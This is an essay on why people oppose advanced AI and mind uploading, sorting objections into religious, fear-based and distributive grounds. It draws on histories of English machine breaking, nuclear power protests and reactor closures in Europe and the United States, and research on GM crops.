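# Public opposition to advanced AI and mind uploading: its religious, fear-based and distributive grounds, and how it could shape the transition

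## What it means for a technology to be publicly acceptable, and three grounds for refusing it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Mind uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer that then runs it. Neither exists yet. Both have committed supporters, above all in transhumanism, a movement that believes people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Both also have opponents, some of whom would refuse the technology even if it worked exactly as its builders promise. Most of their reasons fall under one of three claims: that the technology offends God or violates human nature, that it is too dangerous, or that a few people would get the benefits while others bear the burdens.

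### Superintelligence and mind uploading

Definitions of superintelligence vary in strictness. According to Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* (2022), it is usually defined as intelligence that far exceeds human capacities in every domain, though it is unclear how far a system must exceed them to qualify. A looser definition, which requires this in "nearly every" domain, is more useful for understanding opposition, since a machine could take over most work, or escape its makers' control, while still being worse than humans at some tasks. Mandelbaum's paper also explains why superintelligence and mind uploading are so often discussed together. A mind in software could run much faster than a brain and would be fairly cheap to store, so some futurists regard uploading as a route to superintelligence as well as to immortality.

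The proposed method of uploading is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating its workings in software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in stages. Researchers first record the activity of the living brain, as far as their instruments allow. After death they preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Finally, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, run the network on a computer, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

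The mapping stage destroys the brain, as it would in most proposals for uploading a human. Only the software would remain, and much of the argument over uploading is about whether that software would be the same person or a replica of someone who had died.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from imitation, so a chatbot that mimics a dead relative is not an upload. A language model trained on someone's diary could write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation in their sense reproduces the causes at work inside the brain, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

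Nobody has uploaded a human being. By late 2026 researchers had complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest, a map of the male fly's brain and nervous system, in September. The largest piece of human brain in the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues measured about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Simulations based on fly wiring diagrams have begun to behave a little like flies. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained network of 172,433 neurons in a simulated body. It reached 95% of the odour sources, against 18% for a network with the connections shuffled.

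Public discussion has already gone further than the science. In March 2026, social media posts described a demonstration by the company Eon Systems as a "fruit fly upload". Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the work a first step. *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, from the nonprofit Carboncopies, criticised such posts for bypassing the rigour science depends on.

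Some researchers doubt that a wiring diagram could carry a mind. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, where six brain researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discuss uploading, the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that scientists have long had the worm's complete diagram and still cannot emulate its brain activity. Minnick and colleagues also found pathways that their fly could not drive, in one case because the diagram leaves out electrical synapses. Mandelbaum has a philosophical doubt. A belief may be only a state that plays a certain role in thought and action, which software could copy, but the experience of seeing green does not seem to be like that. These doubts are predictions about whether uploading would work, and the people who hold them may not object to the attempt.

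### Acceptability, use and levels of opposition

A technology is publicly acceptable if a population would tolerate its development and use. This differs from whether individuals buy or use it, and the two can move in opposite directions. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of American adults who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. These figures do not show how many individuals both started using AI and came to think worse of it, but a person can consistently use a technology and oppose it. An office worker may use a chatbot because the employer expects it and still vote for a candidate who promises to restrain AI companies, while someone who never uses one may see no reason to stop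 others.

What makes a use of AI acceptable is an empirical question. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) proposed that people judge an application by five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) and predicted that together these would explain at least half of the variation in acceptability between applications. The proposal adds three qualities to the common picture, in which the public weighs only benefits against risks. None of the five covers who gets the benefits, so a complaint about unfair shares could register only indirectly, perhaps as low benefit or reduced accountability.

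Opposition also varies in how much the opponent has to sacrifice. Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and respondents may never have considered the question before. Their answers also depend on its wording. A forced-choice question, which makes people pick between stated options, often gives a different result from a simple support-or-oppose question.

Voting or buying demands more of people than answering a survey. Voters have to weigh AI against taxes, housing and everything else a candidate stands for, so a lot depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, rather than what they say when asked. A shopper who pays extra for food without genetically modified ingredients shows that the issue matters enough to spend money on, which a survey answer cannot show.

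Organised resistance includes lawsuits, strikes, blockades and sabotage. Few people join it, because it takes time and money and sometimes risks prison, but those few can stop a project that a lukewarm majority would have allowed. Evidence about one level of opposition is therefore poor evidence about another. Most people may oppose a technology in polls without changing how they vote, and a small movement may win even when polls show that most people disagree with it.

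### The religious, fear-based and distributive objections

The religious objection is that a technology usurps God's role, makes an idol, or denies what human beings are meant to be. A couple object on this ground when they refuse a fertility treatment that discards embryos because they believe an embryo is a person from conception. *The Challenge of the Yuck Factor in Public Acceptance*, a review of how people react to new biological materials, describes the feeling behind such refusals as moral disgust, a repugnance at the violation of something one values. It gives human cloning as another case.

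People without a religion can object on very similar grounds. *Bioengineering microbial communities* divides worries about interfering with nature into instrumental ones, based on risks and benefits, and ideational ones, based on the view that the interference itself is wrong. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the McGovern researchers, rejects uploading without appealing to theology, on the ground that she is her body as much as her thoughts.

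The fear-based objection is that a technology is too dangerous or too uncontrollable to allow. For example, a family might oppose a nearby nuclear reactor because it might melt down. The term "fear-based" is neutral about whether the danger is real. Some fears have proved justified and others have not, and experts disagree about whether the danger from superintelligence is real.

The distributive objection is that a few people would take a technology's gains or power while others bear its burdens. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are an example. Americans in the Quinnipiac poll opposed having one in their own community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents chose electricity costs as a reason from a list of three that also included water use and noise. The poll therefore doesn't measure how electricity costs would rank against, say, a dislike of AI itself.

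### What could answer each objection

These objections call for different remedies. Evidence of safety can address fear. If years of operation show that accidents are much rarer than people supposed, someone who objected only to the accidents has little reason left. Sharing the benefits can address a distributive complaint, for example through lower bills for neighbours or compensation for workers who lose their jobs. Neither remedy can replace the other, because a household's bill can rise even if the reactor is safe, and compensating people does not reduce the risk of an accident.

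Neither remedy addresses the belief that a technology is wrong in itself. Someone who thinks that cloning a human being violates human dignity will object just as much to a safe clone, or to a programme that offers cloning free to the poor. Such a person may settle for a ban, or at least for a guarantee that nobody will make them take part.

Even a remedy that matches the objection can fall short. Safety evidence persuades only those who trust the people producing it, and tests on existing AI systems provide little evidence about one far more capable than any yet built. A distributive complaint may be more about power than money. For example, lower prices would not address a farmer's objection to depending on one seed company.

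To estimate how many people think a technology is wrong whatever its effects, survey researchers ask opponents to suppose that it had turned out well. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of gene editing in the United States and Canada, cites a 2016 survey in which 45% of the American sample opposed genetic modification under any conditions. The study connects such answers with "taboo trade-offs", choices that people refuse even to consider because they find the question repugnant.

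*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. An earlier version of the paper reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four applications it covered: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI. The research also examined 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, in which AI was moralised about as much as vaccines and genetically modified organisms, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

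When people are asked to suppose a technology were safe, their answers probably overstate how fixed their convictions are, though nobody knows by how much. Respondents who distrust AI companies may not accept the supposition, and it is easy to tell a researcher that nothing would change your mind. An unconditional refusal also need not be religious. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measured principled opposition with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, which an atheist can affirm as readily as a believer. According to the study, measuring opposition that depends on consequences would require different questions that vary a weapon's expected performance, its legality or the harm it does to civilians.

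### How the grounds combine

Opponents of a technology usually object on more than one ground. *The three main monotheistic religions and gm food technology* lists complaints about genetically modified food that include risks to the environment and to the people who eat it, the domination of world food production by a few multinational companies, and the loss of plants' original genetic character. One campaigner could make all of these complaints. The McGovern researchers also give several kinds of reasons. Besides her point about the body, Lienkaemper finds it selfish to work on digital immortality instead of preserving the Earth's ecosystems. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student, worries that uploading might copy a mind while the original person dies. She also worries about who would have access to uploading and what rights digital minds would have.

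A movement with several grounds for opposing a technology is harder to defeat. If it loses the argument about safety, it can still argue about corporate power, and people who disagree about God can agree on a moratorium, a temporary halt to a technology by law or agreement. Its motives are also harder to identify, because the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that move them. Safety regulators consider evidence about risk, so someone with a religious objection has a motive to talk about risk. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* offers some support for this suspicion. A single underlying factor best fitted its participants' attitudes to four quite different applications, which the paper takes as a sign that the moral reaction comes first and the reasoning afterwards. However, a general distrust of the companies that make AI could produce much the same pattern.

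### The choice of cases

The three grounds mix easily, so the most instructive historical cases are those in which one stands out. The distributive objection is clearest in the case of England's machine breakers, who fought over wages and livelihoods between 1811 and 1832. Fear stands out in opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and the religious objection in opposition to test-tube babies, embryo research and human cloning. The present disputes over AI come next, and then uploading, where all three grounds apply at once.

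This selection includes only technologies that provoked a fight, and many others provoked none, so the cases can show how opposition works and what has ended it, but not how likely it is to arise. Many of the men who broke stocking frames knew the machines from working at them, whereas people who condemn uploading are judging a description of something that may never exist. Almost everything known about their views comes from answers to researchers' questions.

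## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Between 1811 and 1832 English workers destroyed stocking frames, shearing machines, power looms and threshing machines in several waves. The Luddites of 1811 to 1816 worked in textiles, and the Swing rioters of 1830 to 1832 were mostly farm labourers. They complained that employers used machines to cut wages, hire cheaper workers or do without workers altogether. Their objection was largely distributive, since few of them thought machinery sinful or feared that it would injure them. Economists have used surviving records to test whether machines caused the violence, whether the violence frightened voters and politicians, and whether the workers were right about how machines would affect them.

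### The Luddites

The movement began in 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, who made stockings on a hand-powered machine called the stocking frame. The frame was more than two centuries old, and the knitters depended on it for their living. They objected to the practices of some hosiers, the merchants who supplied the yarn and sold the stockings. Some hosiers had cut rates of pay, some hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and some sold cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of wide fabric, which soon fell apart and damaged the trade's reputation. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* lists minimum wages, lower prices and a bar on unapprenticed workers among the Luddites' demands. Raiding parties acting in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, broke the frames of hosiers who violated the trade's customs,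 but often spared the frames of those who paid the accepted rate.

In Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by raising its nap and trimming it level with heavy hand shears. Two machines could replace them: the gig mill, which raised the nap with a revolving drum of teasels, and the shearing frame, which trimmed it. The croppers objected to the machines themselves. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms during a spring of high food prices and food riots. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, quotes the historian George Rudé's view that Luddism brought together food rioters, trade unionists, parliamentary reformers and others, and that machine breakers played a fairly modest part in it.

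Most of these trades had first asked Parliament for help. The framework knitters asked in 1778 for a law to regulate their wages, and rioted in Nottingham the next year when the House of Commons rejected it. From 1802 croppers and weavers petitioned for the enforcement of Tudor statutes that banned gig mills and required apprenticeships. Parliament suspended the statutes and in 1809 repealed them. The Commons also rejected cotton weavers' request for a minimum wage. Since Parliament had outlawed unions and collective bargaining in 1799, a knitter whose pay fell had few legal ways to resist.

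The government deployed 12,000 troops against the risings, a larger force than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808, according to *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952). Early in 1812 ministers introduced a bill to make frame breaking a capital crime, and Parliament passed it within weeks, although Lord Byron spoke against it in the House of Lords. In January 1813 a special court at York tried more than sixty men. The authorities hanged three of them for the murder of William Horsfall, a mill owner, and eight days later hanged fourteen more for attacking Rawfolds Mill or for raiding houses in search of arms and money. Attacks in the Midlands recurred until 1816, when raiders wrecked more than fifty lace frames at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat then moved the business to Devon and continued it there.

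### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Farm labourers did it in barns through the winter, beating the crop with a hinged stick called a flail, and it provided up to half of their winter income. A threshing machine driven by horses multiplied a worker's output about five times, and one driven by water about ten. Labourers saw from the start that the machines threatened this income. Griffin describes a farmer at Wimbledon who installed one in 1791 and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops too, and the local labourers threatened to burn it. Even so, labourers in many districts tolerated threshing machines for decades afterwards.

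The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, after poor harvests, and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents. Farmers, landowners and parsons received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Rioters burned haystacks, demanded money and higher wages, and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army restored order. Courts passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

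Machines were only one possible cause of the riots. Landowners had been enclosing the commons where labourers once kept a cow or a few sheep, poor relief was under strain, and news had arrived of revolution in France. To separate the effect of machines from these other possible causes, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning a threshing machine. Most of these advertisements were for farms for sale or to let that had one. They added the machines recorded in official farm surveys and compared where machines and riots occurred across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

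That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared their labourers, which would hide part of the effect. Or something unrecorded may have made certain parishes quicker both to mechanise and to riot, which would exaggerate it. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, as a influence on machine ownership that was unrelated to the labourers' mood. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers preferred to sow wheat on light soils. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and about half as many riots. Before 1830, heavy soil made no detectable difference to unrest. This is the pattern one would expect if soil affected riots only through machines.

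The argument is good, but the evidence from before 1830 is thin, with only 679 usable incidents from newspapers covering seven decades. A bad year for wheat might also have hurt wheat-growing parishes most, whether or not they had machines. The estimate based on soil is that each machine recorded in an advertisement led to between 6.4 and 6.6 additional riots, compared with an average of 0.3 riots per parish. This overstates the effect of each machine in use, because most machines were never advertised. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had an advertisement for one. If advertisements missed machines at that rate everywhere, the estimate would fall to less than one riot per machine in use.

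Labourers' reactions also depended on what else they could do for a living. In the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more remote half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples. Still, the comparisons fit a distributive objection well, since machines led to less unrest where a man who lost his winter work could find a job in a nearby town.

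### Fear of the rioters and the Reform Act

The riots coincided with a struggle over who should be allowed to vote. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament of their own. The Whigs, who wanted a limited reform, took office that November, when the riots were at their height. Their bill passed its second reading in the Commons on 22 March 1831 by 302 votes to 301, and they then called an election that became in effect a referendum on it.

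Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether nearby riots had influenced the 1831 election. They counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Whigs and their Radical allies won an average of 42.9% of a constituency's seats in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. Each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point, enough to account for around 5 of the 14 points gained. When Aidt and Franck compared constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that did not, the riots accounted for about 11 points.

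Aidt and Franck base their argument for causation on how the riots spread. The unrest moved along the main routes from Sevenoaks in Kent, so constituencies many days' walk away tended to see fewer riots, for reasons unconnected with their politics. Estimates based on walking distance were about five times as large as the simple ones and could explain the entire swing. The riots did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830, before most of the violence, which supports their argument. However, distance from Sevenoaks is hard to separate from other differences between the south-east and the rest of England. Once Aidt and Franck accounted for latitude and longitude, distance predicted riots only weakly, although the effect on the vote still passed a statistical test designed for weak predictors.

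Unrest frightened Members of Parliament less than it frightened voters. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* compares how members voted in the one-vote division in March with events in their constituencies. Violence in towns had some influence on their votes, and rural violence had none. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than either. Most members did not live in their constituencies, which may be why burning haystacks alarmed them less than they alarmed voters.

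The riots therefore probably helped reform by influencing the election, which was one of several points where the bill could have failed. They cannot explain why the Whigs wanted reform. The Act of 1832 did not enfranchise the labourers. It raised the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the population, mainly by adding men of some property, and in 1834 the new Parliament made poor relief harsher.

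### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm argued that much machine breaking was "collective bargaining by riot", a practical way for workers without effective unions to put pressure on employers, rather than the blind fury that nineteenth-century defenders of industry tended to describe. The town clerk of Nottingham explained the tactic in an 1814 letter. Knitters who owned their frames could strike by stopping work. Most hosiers, however, rented frames to the knitters and controlled them that way, so the surest means of coercing such a hosier was to destroy his frames. Wrecking the machines also prevented strike-breakers from using them.

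Machine breaking had often succeeded in the previous century. West Country weavers who rioted in 1726 and 1727 won something close to a collective contract, and Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable pay rise. The miners attacked the machinery because it was expensive and belonged to their employers. They had no objection to the machinery itself, which made deep mining possible. Even the threat of damage could be enough. In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked a leading colliery manager whether mine owners on the Tyne and Wear could safely reduce wages, and he thought they could not, given the risk to the mines and their machinery.

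Hobsbawm's phrase "collective bargaining by riot" describes the stocking knitters better than the croppers. Knitters could accept the frame if the rate of pay was right, but no agreement on rates would have kept croppers in work once shearing frames did their job. Hobsbawm treated attacks on labour-saving machines as a separate kind of machine breaking, though he thought that they too were selective. Rioters in Lancashire between 1778 and 1780 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers accepted power presses with little trouble after 1815, but later fought over typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them. These distinctions suggest that the workers did not think machines wrong in themselves.

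### Wages and the long run

Other critics argued that the machine breakers, however rational their tactics, mistook their long-run interest. The radical Thomas Paine considered every labour-saving machine a blessing to humanity (quoted in Robert Skidelsky, Project Syndicate, 2014). The journalist William Cobbett told the Luddites in an open letter of 1816 that the wages employers saved in one trade would pay for work in others. He was less sure after the Swing riots, and in 1831 he asked whether a parish's threshing should be done by labourers or by iron-founders, machine-makers and horses. David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the time, also came to think that workers had good reason to dislike machinery.

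Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker in Britain with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested much of this money, and once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages grew along with productivity.

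On these figures, Paine was right about British workers over a century, and the Luddites about their own prospects. A cropper who was 30 at the time of the York trials would have been 57 in 1840, when wages began to catch up, and many of his workmates would have died. The survivors had no special claim on the gains. The average wage could rise because younger people found better jobs in factories and on the railways, which did little for old croppers whose trade had disappeared.

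Other economic historians dispute the size of Allen's gap. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of national output and found that output per worker grew by about 16% from 1770 to 1820 and real earnings by about 12%. On this account, wages rose slowly because productivity did. In earlier times, population growth this fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so by that standard they held up rather well. Crafts also mentions, without preferring them, two more optimistic estimates, in which real earnings rose by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. *Unreal wages?*, which is based on payments to people hired by the year, concludes that the usual estimates from day wages understate labour incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

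If the higher estimates are correct, the average worker gained within a lifetime, and the case against the machine breakers is stronger. But these are national averages, and they do not measure what happened to croppers or to men who threshed by hand. By Crafts's preferred figures, workers still waited fifty years for a rise of 12%, so a cropper would have had little personal reason to welcome the shearing frame.

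### What machine breaking achieved

The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, but machine breaking sometimes delayed it. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, burned barns and attacked mills. The clothiers of Trowbridge seem to have held back from using the machines afterwards. Petitioners complained in 1816 that gig mills and shearing frames, absent from the town during the war, were now increasing every day. Timing usually worked against resistance. According to Hobsbawm, employers tended to bring in machines when trade was good and few people were out of work. By the time a slump came, new workers were already running the machines. The old hands could still destroy the machines, but they no longer had a role in production that gave them bargaining power.

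The farm labourers, poorer and less organised than the croppers, seem to have done better. They soon lost the wage increases that frightened farmers had granted in 1830, but Hobsbawm judged that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". An earlier discussion paper version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The abstract and conclusions of the 2020 article do not repeat this finding, so it is weaker evidence than their findings on what caused the riots. Even if the slowdown was real, fear of another riot may not fully explain it. Cobbett thought the machines unprofitable anyway, and where many men were underemployed, farmers could hire them cheaply to thresh by hand.

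Some farmers were glad to lose their threshing machines. A magistrates' clerk at Hindon in Wiltshire reported in 1830 that farmers whose machines were still intact were putting them out in the open for the crowds to destroy. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, and the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property. Small manufacturers in the textile districts had behaved in much the same way as the farmers. In Nottinghamshire nobody denounced any Luddites, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

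### Political power and the spread of machines

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that political power decides whether labour-replacing machines spread. In his account, European rulers often blocked such machines for centuries because they feared unrest among workers who would lose their jobs. But in Britain, merchants and manufacturers gained political influence, and governments came to see mechanisation as a source of national strength. The Luddites lost because they had no vote and the army sided with their employers. Frey offers this history partly as a warning about present fears over AI and jobs.

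Hobsbawm's account of the state supports much of this. During the weavers' riots of 1726 and 1727, ministers in London regretted that employers had antagonised the men by arresting rioters, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. From the 1790s the Home Office took a much harder line. The weavers of the 1720s had no more right to vote than the Luddites, which suggests that the government's attitude had changed more than the workers' power.

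Crafts challenges Frey's claim that industrialists took the gains of progress at the expense of labour. According to Crafts, labour's share of national income was 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits also grew, but over the long run this was matched by a fall in the share going to landowners as rent. Landowners dominated Parliament throughout this decline, which complicates any simple link between political power and economic reward. Crafts's figures concern incomes, not policy, so they do not refute Frey's claim about which machines a government will protect.

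The threshing machine is a harder case for that claim. Farm labourers had less political influence than almost anyone in England, and the government crushed their revolt, yet their attacks may have held back a machine more effectively than the Luddites' did. Profitability probably explains part of the difference. Hobsbawm observes that most manufacturers adopted new machines to avoid being bankrupted by competitors who already had them. A mill owner in that position had to replace a broken machine, whereas many farmers in 1830 could return to the flail with little loss.

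## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Unlike the Luddites, most opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops had no wages at stake. They mainly feared injury from radiation or from unforeseen effects of eating or growing GM plants. Nuclear power had serious accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011, which strongly affected when and where countries gave up reactors. Most of Europe refused GM crops although nobody has shown that an approved GM food injured the people who ate it, so fear can stop a technology without a disaster.

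### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarizes years of research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues on why the public and experts disagree about danger. In one study, people ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest. Experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth and swimming tenth.

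The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, but lay people's rankings did not. Lay people worried about how many deaths nuclear power could cause in a very bad year, even though their estimate of its deaths in an average year was the lowest for any of the thirty activities.

To find out what else mattered, the researchers had people rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether the harm was delayed. The ratings fell into two main groups. Dread risk combined a lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covered hazards that seemed new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Nuclear power was at or near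 the worst end of almost every scale, and genetic engineering ranked among the highest on unknown risk. Few people dreaded medical X-rays, although they also expose people to radiation.

These findings describe averages. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that dread and unfamiliarity explain much less of the differences between individuals, and that a sense of tampering with nature adds a good deal to the explanation. If he is right, some of what surveys record as fear is closer to the religious objection. Fear also overlaps with the distributive objection, even in Slovic's own scheme, because dread includes a complaint about fairness.

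Slovic thought the public's view had some basis. A small accident in a poorly understood system can be a sign that worse is possible, whereas a train crash that kills many people may reveal nothing new about trains. This helps explain why an accident that killed nobody could damage a whole industry so badly. The same reasoning applies to fears of losing control of AI.

### Wyhl and Zwentendorf

Organised opposition to nuclear power in Europe began before any of the famous accidents. On 18 February 1975 about 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site of a planned reactor in the West German village of Wyhl, on the Rhine, and stopped the machines. According to Stephen Milder's history for the Environment & Society Portal, they feared radiation and harm to their vines, and they resented officials who cut public debate short. Police cleared the site two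 days later. Some 28,000 people then came to take it back, and protesters stayed for most of the year.

The state government suspended the partial building licence that March. In 1977 a court banned construction, citing design faults, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. A higher court cleared the plant in 1982, which the state government still supported, but in 1983 the state's premier, Lothar Späth, announced that it was not needed for the time being, and it was never built. Visitors from across western Europe hoped to repeat the success elsewhere but mostly failed. The people of the Upper Rhine had spent four years building alliances before the occupation, and the police had also learned from the occupation. At Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, attempted occupations became pitched battles, and utilities completed both plants.

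Austrian opponents of nuclear power stopped a reactor that was ready to run. The government had finished the plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when it held a referendum on 5 November 1978. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who had no objection to reactors a reason to vote no. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election comfortably. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks of the vote, and Zwentendorf never produced electricity. This narrow vote, which was partly about Kreisky, has kept Austria without nuclear power for nearly half a century.

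### The accidents and Germany's exit

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. It released little radiation, and no one has identified a death from it. The accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine was far worse. A reactor exploded there on 26 April 1986 and burned for days, spreading fallout across Europe. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) gives an estimate of tens of thousands of additional cancers over 80 years, most of them undetectable among the cancers that would have occurred anyway. At Fukushima in Japan, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down. The evacuation killed many more people, most of them elderly, than the radiation is known to have.

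Chernobyl appears to have changed votes in Sweden. Rain had deposited radioactive caesium unevenly across the country, and Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, compared contamination levels with election results. Voters in the more contaminated areas were more likely to support the Green Party, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. The change came from people who followed local media closely. Caesium is invisible, so voters had to learn from the news that their area was contaminated.

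In Germany, the accident took much longer to lead to reactor closures. Utilities completed the plants they were already building, the last of them in 1989, and started no more. The Greens, who had grown partly out of the protests of the 1970s, entered the federal government in 1998 with the Social Democrats. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of the existing ones by about 2022. In 2010, Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives, in some cases into the 2030s.

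The Fukushima accident happened a few months later. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks, and the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, the state that contains Wyhl, in an election that same month. Merkel took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline, first temporarily and then permanently, and restored the 2022 deadline for the rest. The tsunami had revealed little about German reactors, but it had given the old opposition a majority when the government was vulnerable. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies.

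A single accident can therefore affect policy for decades if opponents use the public alarm to build lasting institutions. The Greens kept nuclear power on the political agenda between accidents. Once utilities stop ordering reactors, a later government cannot quickly resume building them, because it has to find suppliers, trained workers and investors again.

### France

France experienced the same fallout and news but kept its reactors. It had little oil or gas, and after the 1973 oil crisis the government began building many reactors through the state-owned utility, Électricité de France. The country eventually had 58 reactors, which supplied about 70% of its electricity.

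Nuclear power had many determined opponents in France. Tens of thousands marched on the reactor site at Creys-Malville in 1977, where a police grenade killed a demonstrator, and in 1981 President François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany after years of local resistance. But ministers had launched the national programme without a parliamentary vote, and the courts rarely stopped a project. Elections to the National Assembly also favoured large parties, so the Greens could not gain the position they had in Germany. By the time of Chernobyl, most of the reactors were running or under construction, and closing them would have meant replacing most of the country's electricity.

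### Protest or building costs

Reactor construction also nearly stopped in the United States, but researchers disagree over how much fear contributed. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power and halted the industry's growth. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with reactors could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. Their estimate starts from an official ambition to have 1,000 reactors by 2000, which was never realistic. According to Scientific American, about 500 large reactors would generate all the electricity Americans consume on average.

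The American nuclear industry was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010, 40% came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey, 2013, *Three Mile Island*). According to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Hultman and Koomey, 2011), utilities had planned for electricity demand to grow by 7% a year, but after the oil shocks it grew by about 3%. By 1975 their spare capacity had risen to 35% of peak demand, compared with their usual target of 15 to 20%. Interest rates then climbed to around 20%, which was ruinous for projects that took years to earn anything. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

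Construction costs were rising too. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity, although engineers usually expect practice to make a design cheaper. For one standard design, indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules were only part of the reason, as workers were also less productive than planners had assumed and builders often changed designs to suit conditions on site.

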